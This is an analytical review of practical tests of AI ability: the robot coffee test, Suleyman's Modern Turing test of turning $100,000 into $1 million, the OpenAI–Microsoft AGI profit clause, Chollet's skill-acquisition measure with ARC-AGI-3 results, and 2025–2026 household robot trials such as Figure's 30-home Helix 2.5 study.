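*The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a post on an investment firm's blog, reports a forecast that uses a stricter wording of the test. The robot has to make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home.

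| | Adams and colleagues | Goertzel's short version | Wording in Gunz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | One | One | Three places as complex as a home |
| Coffee maker | Whatever the household has | A machine with buttons | Not specified |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Help | Answers to questions, but no physical help | Not specified | Not specified |
| Mistakes | Not specified, but the coffee must suit the householder | Not specified | None allowed |

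The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how the household makes coffee. A pod machine needs a capsule, some water and one press of a button. Grinding beans by hand and brewing them in a stovetop pot is much harder, while making instant coffee is much easier. If the robot's builders choose the house, they can control the difficulty, so an independent person should pick the house at random.

None of the three versions has a time limit, so a robot could take all afternoon and still pass. A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, allows 20 minutes and requires a public report on the robot's design and performance. According to the question's terms, which Mantic reproduces, 20 minutes is comparable to the time an average person would take. The limit is generous if the estimate of seven minutes for an experienced person is about right.

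Three homes are still a small sample. A robot that succeeds in 80% of homes has a 51% chance of succeeding in three chosen at random (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adams and colleagues had in mind a child who could cope with the vast majority of homes. To show that a robot could do the same, testers would need many more trials. A robot with a 90% success rate would have slightly less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 29 random homes in a row, so a run of 29 successes would be good evidence that a robot's rate was higher than 90%.

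The ban on mistakes needs a definition of a mistake. People looking for coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen often open the wrong cupboard, and Wozniak included a wrong turn in his account of the task. A strict judge could fail a robot for doing the same. A better rule would count only mistakes that spoil the coffee, damage something or require a person to step in.

The rules on help also don't mention teleoperation. Adams and colleagues forbid physical assistance, but a person could steer the robot's arms from another building without touching it. Epoch AI's assessment covers only robots that act without human control, and the coffee test needs the same condition.

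The versions of the test also don't limit how much a robot may practise beforehand. The child's week in other people's kitchens is part of the argument for the test but not part of its rules. A robot could pass after practising in 10,000 kitchens, which would be impressive engineering but much weaker evidence that it learns readily. Nilsson's scoring rule has the same weakness.

### Forecasts of a pass

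Gunz reports that experts' median forecast for passing the three-home version is 2034. The date deserves little weight because he doesn't name the experts or the survey, or say how many people answered. Readers can't tell whether the respondents have any experience building household robots.

Traders on the Manifold question were more optimistic, putting the chance of a pass before 2029 at 73% in May 2026. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a single well-documented success is easier than three without a mistake. The forecasters were also different people, and those on Manifold were betting only play money.

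Some forecasts mention coffee but leave out most of what makes the test hard. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes the slowest of the 2030 scenarios in a 2025 survey of experts. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people, require a consistent environment and occasionally need human guidance. The post argues that even this scenario, taken as a whole, assumes extremely fast progress. Yet its robots would fail Adams and colleagues' test if they could not make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

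Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* asks about doing a harder task in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030. In July 2025, its 302 forecasters put the chance at 26%. Adams and colleagues argued that a robot that could make coffee anywhere could soon learn any similar chore, so one might expect this figure to be closer to Manifold's 73%. The comparison is rough, because the two forecasts were ten months apart and a professional cook needs skills that no household chore requires. But it gives some reason to think that forecasters expect a robot to master coffee well before it can cook.

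## Suleyman's view: an AI that can turn $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman first described his test in 2023, when he ran the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, and he has repeated it since becoming head of Microsoft AI. He wanted a machine that could take a goal and some money and do whatever work turned out to be necessary, whereas Nilsson wanted one that could learn a long list of jobs.

### The instruction

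In his essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Suleyman gave the AI a single instruction: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes nearly the same instruction from his book *The Coming Wave*, with Amazon as the platform.

Suppose the AI settles on a bicycle basket that folds flat. It first has to research what cyclists buy and what they complain about. Then it must design the basket, find a factory, negotiate a price, book shipping, write the listing and run the advertising. Fortune (2023) adds that the product idea should be original, which would rule out reselling an existing basket. Once sales begin, the AI has to adjust. If a tenth of the baskets come back with a broken clasp, it must get the factory to change the part and decide what to do with the 3,000 baskets still in the warehouse.

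Suleyman thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already outline a strategy and draft the advertising copy, but it could not tie such steps together over months. He said doing so would require better hierarchical planning (splitting a distant goal into smaller ones and fitting them into a single process), a reliable memory, and up-to-date information about things like components and logistics.

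The loosest rule on human help lets people approve "various points" along the way, and Suleyman set no limit on these approvals. A person who refuses to approve a foolish order for 20,000 baskets supplies the business judgment that the test is meant to detect in the AI. A stricter rule would let the person refuse only what is illegal or dangerous and require a public record of every refusal.

### Artificial capable intelligence

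Suleyman calls a system that could pass this test "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI. He used the term for the stage between the AI already on people's phones and a speculative AGI that might arrive someday, and complained that people in 2023 talked only about those two. His summary of *The Coming Wave* for Next Big Idea Club describes ACIs as systems that achieve a wide range of predetermined goals on their own, whereas chatbots only produce words.

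He wanted the category for a practical reason. A government worried about job losses needs to know what machines can do, and it can find that out without settling whether they think. He also meant the test as a warning, writing that systems able to pass it could help win elections, run infrastructure and hack into a rival's core systems. One profitable basket shop would be weak evidence that a system could do all that, though each of these projects does need the same long chain of planning and action. He thought there would probably have to be a pause before anyone released such a system, so he was not sure that anyone should run the test yet.

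By February 2026, Suleyman expected a much shorter gap between ACI and AGI. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which he expected an AI to pass the test that year and "professional-grade AGI" for white-collar work to arrive within 12 to 18 months. The gap probably narrowed partly because he defined professional-grade AGI as a system that can do most of what a regular professional does in a day, which is a lower bar than many definitions of AGI set.

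### The case for the test

The best argument for Suleyman's test is that nobody can write out the answers in advance. Developers can prepare a model for a known exam, and Davis pointed out that examiners leave out whatever they take for granted in people. Running a business tests much more of it. For example, an AI that doesn't know that people buy fewer bicycle baskets in November will order too many in October and lose money, though no examiner would have thought to ask about it.

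Customers also evaluate the AI's work by deciding whether to buy its products, so the test needs no appointed judge or agreed standard for acceptable work. A shopper who buys a basket doesn't care who designed it and isn't trying to assess anyone's intelligence. An outsider can then check the resulting figure in the accounts.

The length of the test also matters, because a mistake in the first week, such as signing a contract that makes returns expensive, may not do its damage until the third month. The AI then has to notice the problem and pay for it with the money it has left. Few tests made up of separate tasks have consequences like these, because each task starts afresh.

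The test also doesn't require the AI to do physical work itself. A basket has to be made in a factory and transported by lorry, but the AI can pay other people to do both, as most company directors do.

Finally, passing the test would matter in itself. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov changed little outside chess, but an AI that could reliably multiply money by running a business would immediately be worth a lot to its owner. Suleyman also argued that because most of the world's economic output passes through screens in some way, an AI that could run a shop could do a vast range of other business tasks. A single pass would not establish this economic forecast, which is much easier to dispute than the AI's value to its owner.

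### Revenue, profit or final wealth

The instruction to "make $1 million" could mean selling goods worth $1 million, earning $1 million in profit, or finishing with $1 million including the starting money. The table shows what each reading requires if the business keeps 5% of its sales as profit, a thin but ordinary margin for a retailer.

| What has to reach $1 million | Sales needed | Profit | Money at the end |
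|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Final wealth | $18 million | $900,000 | $1 million |
| Profit | $20 million | $1 million | $1.1 million |

If the $1 million means revenue, the AI doesn't need to make a profit. It could lose nine cents on every dollar of sales and still reach $1 million of revenue with $10,000 left in the bank. Passing would then be evidence that it can organise a lot of work, but little evidence that it can run a business.

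The difference is even clearer in how fast the money has to turn over. Suppose the AI spends all its money on stock and other costs, sells everything at a 5% margin, and starts again with the proceeds. Each round multiplies its money by about 1.05. It reaches $1 million of total revenue in the eighth round, but needs 45 rounds to hold $1 million. Over six months, the first requires a round about every three weeks and the second a round about every four days. No factory will make and ship a new batch of baskets every four days, so to pass on the stricter readings, the AI would need suppliers willing to wait for payment or a product with a far better margin. At a 50% margin, its money doubles each round and four rounds are enough.

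Most competent shopkeepers never multiply their money by ten in a few months, so the stricter readings of the test require the AI to find an unusually good opportunity as well as to manage a business competently. Hackaday objects that by this measure most people aren't intelligent either. That would be a serious problem for a test of human-level AI, but it matters less for Suleyman, who says he isn't measuring intelligence.

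His essay uses neither "revenue" nor "profit", and reporters have interpreted the $1 million differently. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* takes it to mean profit. Verdict describes an AI that grows $100,000 to $1 million through a series of investments, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) also describes an AI that invests the money. Both give the correct final figure but omit the product, the factory and the customers, which are central to his test.

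Suleyman's wording best fits a target of $1 million in final wealth. He called the $100,000 an investment, which suggests he cared about the return, and in January 2026 he spoke of turning $100,000 into $1 million. His 2023 wording could also refer to revenue, since online sellers often describe a shop by its sales, but the 2026 wording doesn't fit that reading. Profit and final wealth differ only by the original $100,000, so it hardly matters which of the two he meant.

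A fair trial would still need some accounting rules. The AI might end with $600,000 in cash and a warehouse full of baskets that it values at $400,000. The simplest rule is to count only the cash left after paying every bill. The bills should include the cost of running the AI, although this matters less than it once did. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), notes on a podcast with Suleyman, reports him saying that the cost of running models had fallen about a hundredfold in two years.

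### The restatement of 2026 and the forecasts

In January 2026 Suleyman posted a new version of the test on X, asking whether an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, could "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million" (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman* explains that the test should show whether AI can plan and make decisions while following real-world rules.

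The word "legally" is an improvement, since the 2023 instruction did not exclude fraud. But the 2026 version drops both the retail platform and the time limit, so a system with no intelligence could now pass by leaving the money invested. Hackaday's writer joked that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass if the investments had long enough to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 becomes $1 million in 34 years. Suleyman probably meant the post as shorthand, because a month later he was again telling the Financial Times about an AI that invents a product, builds a business and markets it.

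Suleyman has forecast a pass, or something close to one, at least five times: in the essay, the book, the podcast, the Financial Times interview and a remark at Davos that *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* reports.

| Occasion | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, July 2023 | Something like this "could be as little as two years away" | Mid-2025 at the earliest |
| *The Coming Wave*, 2023 | A pass with a few minor human interventions within a year, and probably with none in three to five years | 2024, then 2026 to 2028 |
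| Davos, January 2024 | AI can create and run its own business within five years | By January 2029 |
| Podcast, December 2025 | A pass within two years | By December 2027 |
| Financial Times, February 2026 | A pass this year | By the end of 2026 |

The podcast forecast may have been more tentative than it looks. TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleiman on the Coming Age of AI Agents* summarises the same conversation and reports him saying only that passing the test is "within view" in the next couple of years.

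Nobody appears to have publicly claimed a pass by early December 2026. The book's first forecast therefore appears to have failed, and the one Suleyman gave the Financial Times has less than four weeks left. His forecast of a pass without human help remains open until 2028.

The publicized attempts differed from Suleyman's test. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) compares it with HustleGPT, a 2023 experiment with a budget of $100. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that in July the start-up Skyfall AI was still looking for a small software or online retail business for its AI to run, and would pay up to $1 million for one. Even a great success there would not pass the test, because the AI would start with a working product and paying customers.

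The lack of a claim to have passed this test is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary benchmark. A laboratory will usually publicize a record score, but someone whose AI had found a way to turn $100,000 into $1 million would have good reason to keep the method secret and use it again.

### Profit as a definition of AGI

Microsoft also took part in the best-known attempt to define AGI by profit. When it invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Both companies needed to know what would count as AGI, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

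Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. It said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, which was about $100 billion according to documents for investors.

Press reports differ on how the profit condition fitted with OpenAI's charter. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a two-part definition, under which the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the profit condition as a separate milestone called "sufficient AGI". It also reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than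 an advanced human programmer, and that some Microsoft executives had thought the whole clause "arbitrary and unenforceable".

They had a point. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so $100 billion in profits would not have appeared in its accounts for years. But under the reported wording, its systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and OpenAI could have argued from a sales forecast that they already could. The figure also came from what the early investors had negotiated, so if they had settled for half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion.

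The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. But its exclusive rights would still end with AGI, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with it once the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not give the panel a definition of AGI, and in a joint statement in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

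Two months later, in April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported the same. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a further revision, but the April terms had already ended the exclusivity.

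The $100 billion threshold and Suleyman's $1 million are both amounts of money offered as evidence about AI, but the money comes from different sources. OpenAI earns its revenue by selling AI to people who decide what to do with it. If a billion customers each brought in $100 of profit, the company would reach $100 billion even if its product only helped them write emails. Thousands of employees would have set the prices, signed the contracts and built the data centres. The profit would show that customers found the product worth paying for and that OpenAI could supply it for less than they paid.

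A company with a very capable AI can also make little profit. If OpenAI gave its best model away, or a rival forced it to sell at cost, its profits would vanish but the model would be just as capable. In Suleyman's test, the AI makes the commercial decisions itself and the customers pay for baskets, so the profit depends much more directly on what the AI does.

The two kinds of profit would be the same only if a company let its AI run the company's business. If OpenAI gave a model a budget and let it run a product line, the profit from that line would be the kind of evidence Suleyman wants, as long as OpenAI also published which decisions its employees had made.

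## The objection that paid work does not measure intelligence

Some AI researchers object that tests of paid work don't measure intelligence, because a machine can do a job well without being intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but calls it "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

### Skill that developers can buy

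The argument comes from François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task depends heavily on what a system starts with and how much practice it gets. Engineers can write knowledge of the task into the program, or they can train it on examples of almost every situation that could arise. Either way, more resources can produce more skill, but the system may still be useless for anything else.

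Chollet's simplest example is a table that stores situations together with the right response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it would barely generalise. A real case is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

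In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program doesn't need such abilities to play well. Much of the intelligence involved belongs to its engineers, and Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

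This is also his answer to the old complaint that critics of AI keep deciding a task never needed thought as soon as a program can do it. He thinks the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. In his view, skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

By this standard, the coffee test is better than an exam in a known subject, because the robot's engineers don't know the kitchen in advance. Chollet says a robot that passed it would show flexibility within a broad category such as household tasks. He reserves the word "intelligence" for the wider ability to take on entirely new kinds of task.

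### What Chollet's measure compares

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some averaging, a system's credit for one task is:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The last three quantities all refer to the shortest program that would do the task to an adequate standard:

- **Prior knowledge** is the share of that program's information that the system already contains before training.
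- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the program's length. A slow learner that needs the same lesson five times accumulates more experience than a quick learner that needs it once.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if nothing in the task goes beyond what they already have.

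The full measure averages this credit over all the tasks. A system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

Suppose two robots learn to pack boxes. Each starts with 30% of what the job requires, learns another 50% in training, and has to work out the remaining 20% when a customer orders something with an awkward shape. Take the value of the skill as 1. The first robot absorbs every lesson immediately, so its credit is 0.2 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.25. The second needs so much repetition that its experience adds up to 1.7, so its credit is 0.2 ÷ (0.3 + 1.7) = 0.10.

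Both robots end up packing equally well, so the employment test gives them the same score. If the engineers had instead trained a robot on every object the warehouse would ever ship, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and the robot would get no credit for intelligence, however well it packed.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right, since a doctor who learned medicine slowly may still reason very well about a difficult case.

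The measure is also hard to apply, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Testers therefore need a proxy here too, such as ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions a system needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people needed when they first played it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

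The scores then rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the best verified score in July was still only 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says the low score was puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The score was low partly because the official setup didn't preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

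By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected that AI might need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but in that setup Astra needed about half as many per level as people did.

This is good evidence that Astra can learn a new game from little experience of it. But the number of actions measures only experience within the game, while Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge. The designers tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by leaving out language and anything people learn at school, but they can't check how much of what a model learned in training helps it play. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the games and only a modest one on the formula.

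### A bundle of narrow programs

A long list of jobs does not meet Chollet's objection if developers know the list in advance. Developing skill at 1,500 jobs takes far more resources than developing it at one, but developers can still work on the skills one at a time and combine them in the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues.

Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, called a similar collection a "Kludge AI", which would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He noted that individual people are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at only a few.

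He thought a Kludge AI might even show something like the general factor in human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. More computing power would improve many of its programs at once, so their scores would rise together. But it would lack the ability to use what it had learned in one field to help it in another.

IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, had the same weakness. Adams and colleagues wrote that engineers would have to reprogram it substantially before it could work in insurance or a call centre. They compared this to a person needing brain surgery before every new kind of task.

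They also gave two replies to their own objection. First, they didn't rule out that human intelligence is itself something like a big switch statement, in which case the objection would apply to people as well. Second, if the tasks on the list require learning, the switch will choose between programs that can each learn a great deal.

In principle, Nilsson's demand for one educable system excludes a switch statement that selects among separate programs. Today's leading models meet the demand for one system, since a single model can write software, summarise a contract and play an unfamiliar game. But AI companies pay lawyers, bankers and programmers to write and mark exercises for their models, so a model's skill at reviewing contracts may be partly bought, in Chollet's sense, with training data. A single network can hold many separately trained skills, just as a collection of programs can.

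The results on unfamiliar games are more informative than the number of systems, because nobody can put a program for an unpublished game into the bundle beforehand. In one setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the patrols would go.

In Chollet's formal account, an intelligent system is whatever generates programs, and skill belongs to the programs. The best current models are quite close to this because they can write a program they lack when they meet a new task, so they are more than a large set of fixed programs with a rule for choosing among them. Their scores on occupations they have trained for are still poor evidence of general ability. A fairer employment test would choose its jobs only after the developers had finished training.

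### Doing the job another way

Even a machine that has learned a job properly may do it very differently from a person. Chess is the best-known example. In their 1958 paper, Newell and his colleagues expected a lot of a chess machine, but they also warned that there might be a trick, though they saw no sign of one. The trick might be to human chess "as the wheel to the human leg" (quoted by MIRI), meaning quite unlike the human method but extremely effective.

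In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring researchers very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. But Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. People need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, and researchers had wrongly assumed that a machine would too.

Google's driverless car, which drives on roads mapped in advance, is a closer precedent because driving is a paid occupation. Muehlhauser notes that such a car must act by itself at high speed in the real world and may in rare cases face a moral dilemma.

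Farming is an even plainer example. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines have since taken over most of that work. Tractors and harvesters might eventually have scored close to 50% on an employment test drawn up at that time and weighted by number of workers.

These precedents show that people are bad at guessing which jobs require general intelligence, so a short list of jobs is a risky test. They don't show that every occupation has a shortcut. Engineers had to find a new shortcut for each kind of work, and finding 1,500 would be very expensive without a system that could learn.

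The typist's job illustrates the problem with using human tests to measure AI. Davis points out in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that employers compared typists by speed and errors per page, measures that are irrelevant to word-processing software. The software largely displaced typists even though it couldn't feed paper, change a ribbon or give a frank opinion of a letter.

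Machines can also pass exams without having the ability being tested. Davis describes a test in which programs had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The programs did fairly well, but researchers later found that they could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the contradictions had often just added a "not". A vocational exam could easily contain similar giveaways that no human candidate would notice.

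Davis wrote when GPT-3 was new, and many of the weaknesses he lists are now out of date. His worry about rare but grotesque errors remains more relevant. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake in one case out of 1,000, an exam with 100 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Davis still thinks the most reliable tests measure how well an AI does a well-defined task in a particular workplace, including when the data contain mistakes or a case is unusual. For broader tasks, he would rather have a list of strengths and weaknesses than a single score. His objection therefore counts heavily against human exams and a single score for the whole economy, but much less against testing a machine on the job.

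### Intelligent people who would fail

Plainly intelligent people can also score poorly on the work tests. Most adults could not turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, but that doesn't mean they can't think. Children hold no jobs, so a bright nine-year-old would score close to zero on the employment test. The coffee test is fairer to children, but a paralysed mathematician would fail it.

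How much this objection matters depends on what one concludes from a machine's failure. It matters little for Suleyman but more for Nilsson, whose argument is strongest when a machine fails.

He could answer that he was comparing machines with the whole range of work that people do, which no child is expected to match. The employment test would then still be a valid measure of how much human work a machine can do, but a low score couldn't show that a machine lacks intelligence, any more than it can show that a child does. Chollet's measure is fairer to children because it is based on how quickly someone learns rather than on what they can already do.

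### The tests as research challenges

A test that measures intelligence badly might still give researchers a useful goal. In 2005, *AI Magazine* published Nilsson's proposal and an article in which another AI researcher set out criteria for a good challenge. He asked which challenges would lead to more capable machines, and set aside the question of whether machines can think. His main example was robot soccer, in which teams compete every year under gradually harder rules and hope eventually to beat the human world champions.

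The table applies six of his criteria to the work tests.

| Criterion | Employment test | Coffee test | Modern Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple rule for success | No: people have to agree what is acceptable and how to count jobs | Mostly, once the rules say what counts as a mistake | Mostly, once the rules say what must reach $1 million |
| Steps that are each slightly out of reach | Yes: researchers can add jobs one at a time | Partly: they can start with easier kitchens | Partly: they can start with lower targets |
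| Failures that show what to fix | Partly: the score shows which jobs went wrong | Yes: observers can see where the robot got stuck | No: a loss can have many causes |
| Cheap and frequent attempts | No | Partly: attempts are short, but robots are expensive | No: each attempt takes months and $100,000 |
| Wide scope | Yes | No: one chore, though in any home | Partly: any product, but one kind of business |
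| Enough room to make revealing mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Modern Turing test gives the least useful feedback, because a team that lost its $100,000 might not know whether the AI had planned badly or had chosen a product that went out of fashion. The coffee test is the best in this respect, since anyone can see when a robot pours water next to the cup.

The employment test has the widest scope, but Nilsson's rule that a machine must do a job acceptably conflicts with the 2005 criteria, which put breadth before quality. Those criteria treat a program that plays any two-person strategy game badly as a good start, and one that plays only chess brilliantly as a thing of the past. The reasoning is that children do many things poorly but are already complete agents who can improve.

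Under Nilsson's rule, a machine that did all 22 of his sample jobs at half the acceptable standard would score zero, while one that did two of them perfectly and nothing else would score 9%. Averaging the quality of the work over all the jobs would fix this and show progress much earlier.

### What a machine can do

Defenders of the work tests can reply that they only want to know what a machine can do, which requires no theory of intelligence. Chollet grants much of this, saying that skill at a task is a good measure if doing that task, exactly as specified, is all people want from the system. A government would have to prepare for job losses even if the machines causing them were just 1,500 narrow programs and a switch that selected the right one for each job.

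The reply is less successful when someone draws conclusions about work the machine hasn't done. Jobs change when a law changes or a customer wants something new, and a system that engineers prepared for particular tasks may need them to adapt it each time. Suleyman goes beyond the evidence when he generalises from running a shop to other business tasks, and Nilsson would do the same if he treated success at a fixed list of jobs as proof of human-level AI. Both would need evidence of how the system copes with unfamiliar work, which is what Chollet wants to measure.

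But a test of learning can't replace a test of work either, because an employer who looks only at a high puzzle score may expect too much. The critics worried that developers would produce skill at jobs without producing a machine that could learn, and some results from late 2026 suggest almost the opposite problem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a special setup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the same model and five others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

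## Can one household chore stand for general ability?

Adams and colleagues' defence of the coffee test depended on a guess that preparing a robot for every kitchen in advance would cost more than building one that could learn household chores in general. No robot appears to have publicly met their protocol by early December 2026, but several have done other chores in unfamiliar homes. Those results are the best evidence so far on whether the guess was right.

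### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The first detailed results came in 2025 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues describe a model that controls a mobile robot with arms. They took the robot to kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data and gave it general instructions, such as putting the dishes in the sink or wiping up a spill. The robot worked for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The model first predicts the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it.

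Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web. This supports Adams and colleagues, because it suggests that experience of quite different things helps a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. However, the robot often failed at the first try, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

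Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks and found that, as of February 2026, none had reached even a pilot deployment in homes. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest. For cooking, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish, robots had done only parts of the task or done it badly. Robots took two to ten times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a small problem at home, where the owner can do something else in the meantime.

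The main obstacle they found was transfer, which means carrying a skill over to new places and objects. A company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, but households buy new pans and move the furniture. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. The items were simple and uniform, so this result is weak evidence of how well the machines would fold mixed laundry in an unfamiliar home.

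Rivière and Denain found some gaps that matter for making coffee, though they did not assess that task. Robots had operated almost no kitchen appliances except the dishwasher, and nobody had shown one adapting to unfamiliar controls. The robots that watered plants spilled water on the floor and sometimes poured it over the leaves.

### The trial in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran a much larger test of transfer. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had robots with its new model, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's own write-up, gives the rules and the full counts. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

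| Chore | What counted as success | Time allowed | Helix 2.5 | Same system without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
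| **All three** | | | **237 of 420 (56%)** | **35 of 420 (8%)** |

The last column is the most informative. Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a huge collection of recordings of people's everyday activities. The comparison system had the same design and training on the three chores but was not trained on Index. Since nothing else differed, the rise from 8% to 56% must come almost entirely from that broader training.

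Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the robot's training on the chores. But it had trained the robot to do each chore in other places and used a separate version of the model for each chore. The 56% therefore measures how well the robot does three familiar chores in new homes, not whether it can work out an unfamiliar one.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from a Chinese technology magazine, reports two criticisms from rival roboticists. Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and the robot had failed 183 times. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon, said the figures proved that learning by imitation does not generalise, because a skill that generalises works everywhere and every time.

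Zhao and Ensslen are both developing their own robots, so they are hardly neutral. Zhao is right that nobody would leave such a robot alone with the dishes. Ensslen's definition of generalisation is too strict, because people also sometimes fail in unfamiliar places, so they would not meet it either.

Sunday reports that its robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. If every towel had the same chance of success, a 62% success rate for all four would mean about 89% for each. Sunday's robot would still be ahead, but the two robots folded different items and each company set its own test conditions.

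*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a much worse result, a widely reported figure from Stanford's AI Index. Failure rates depend heavily on which chores and robots the testers choose, so neither 88% nor Figure's 44% describes household robots in general.

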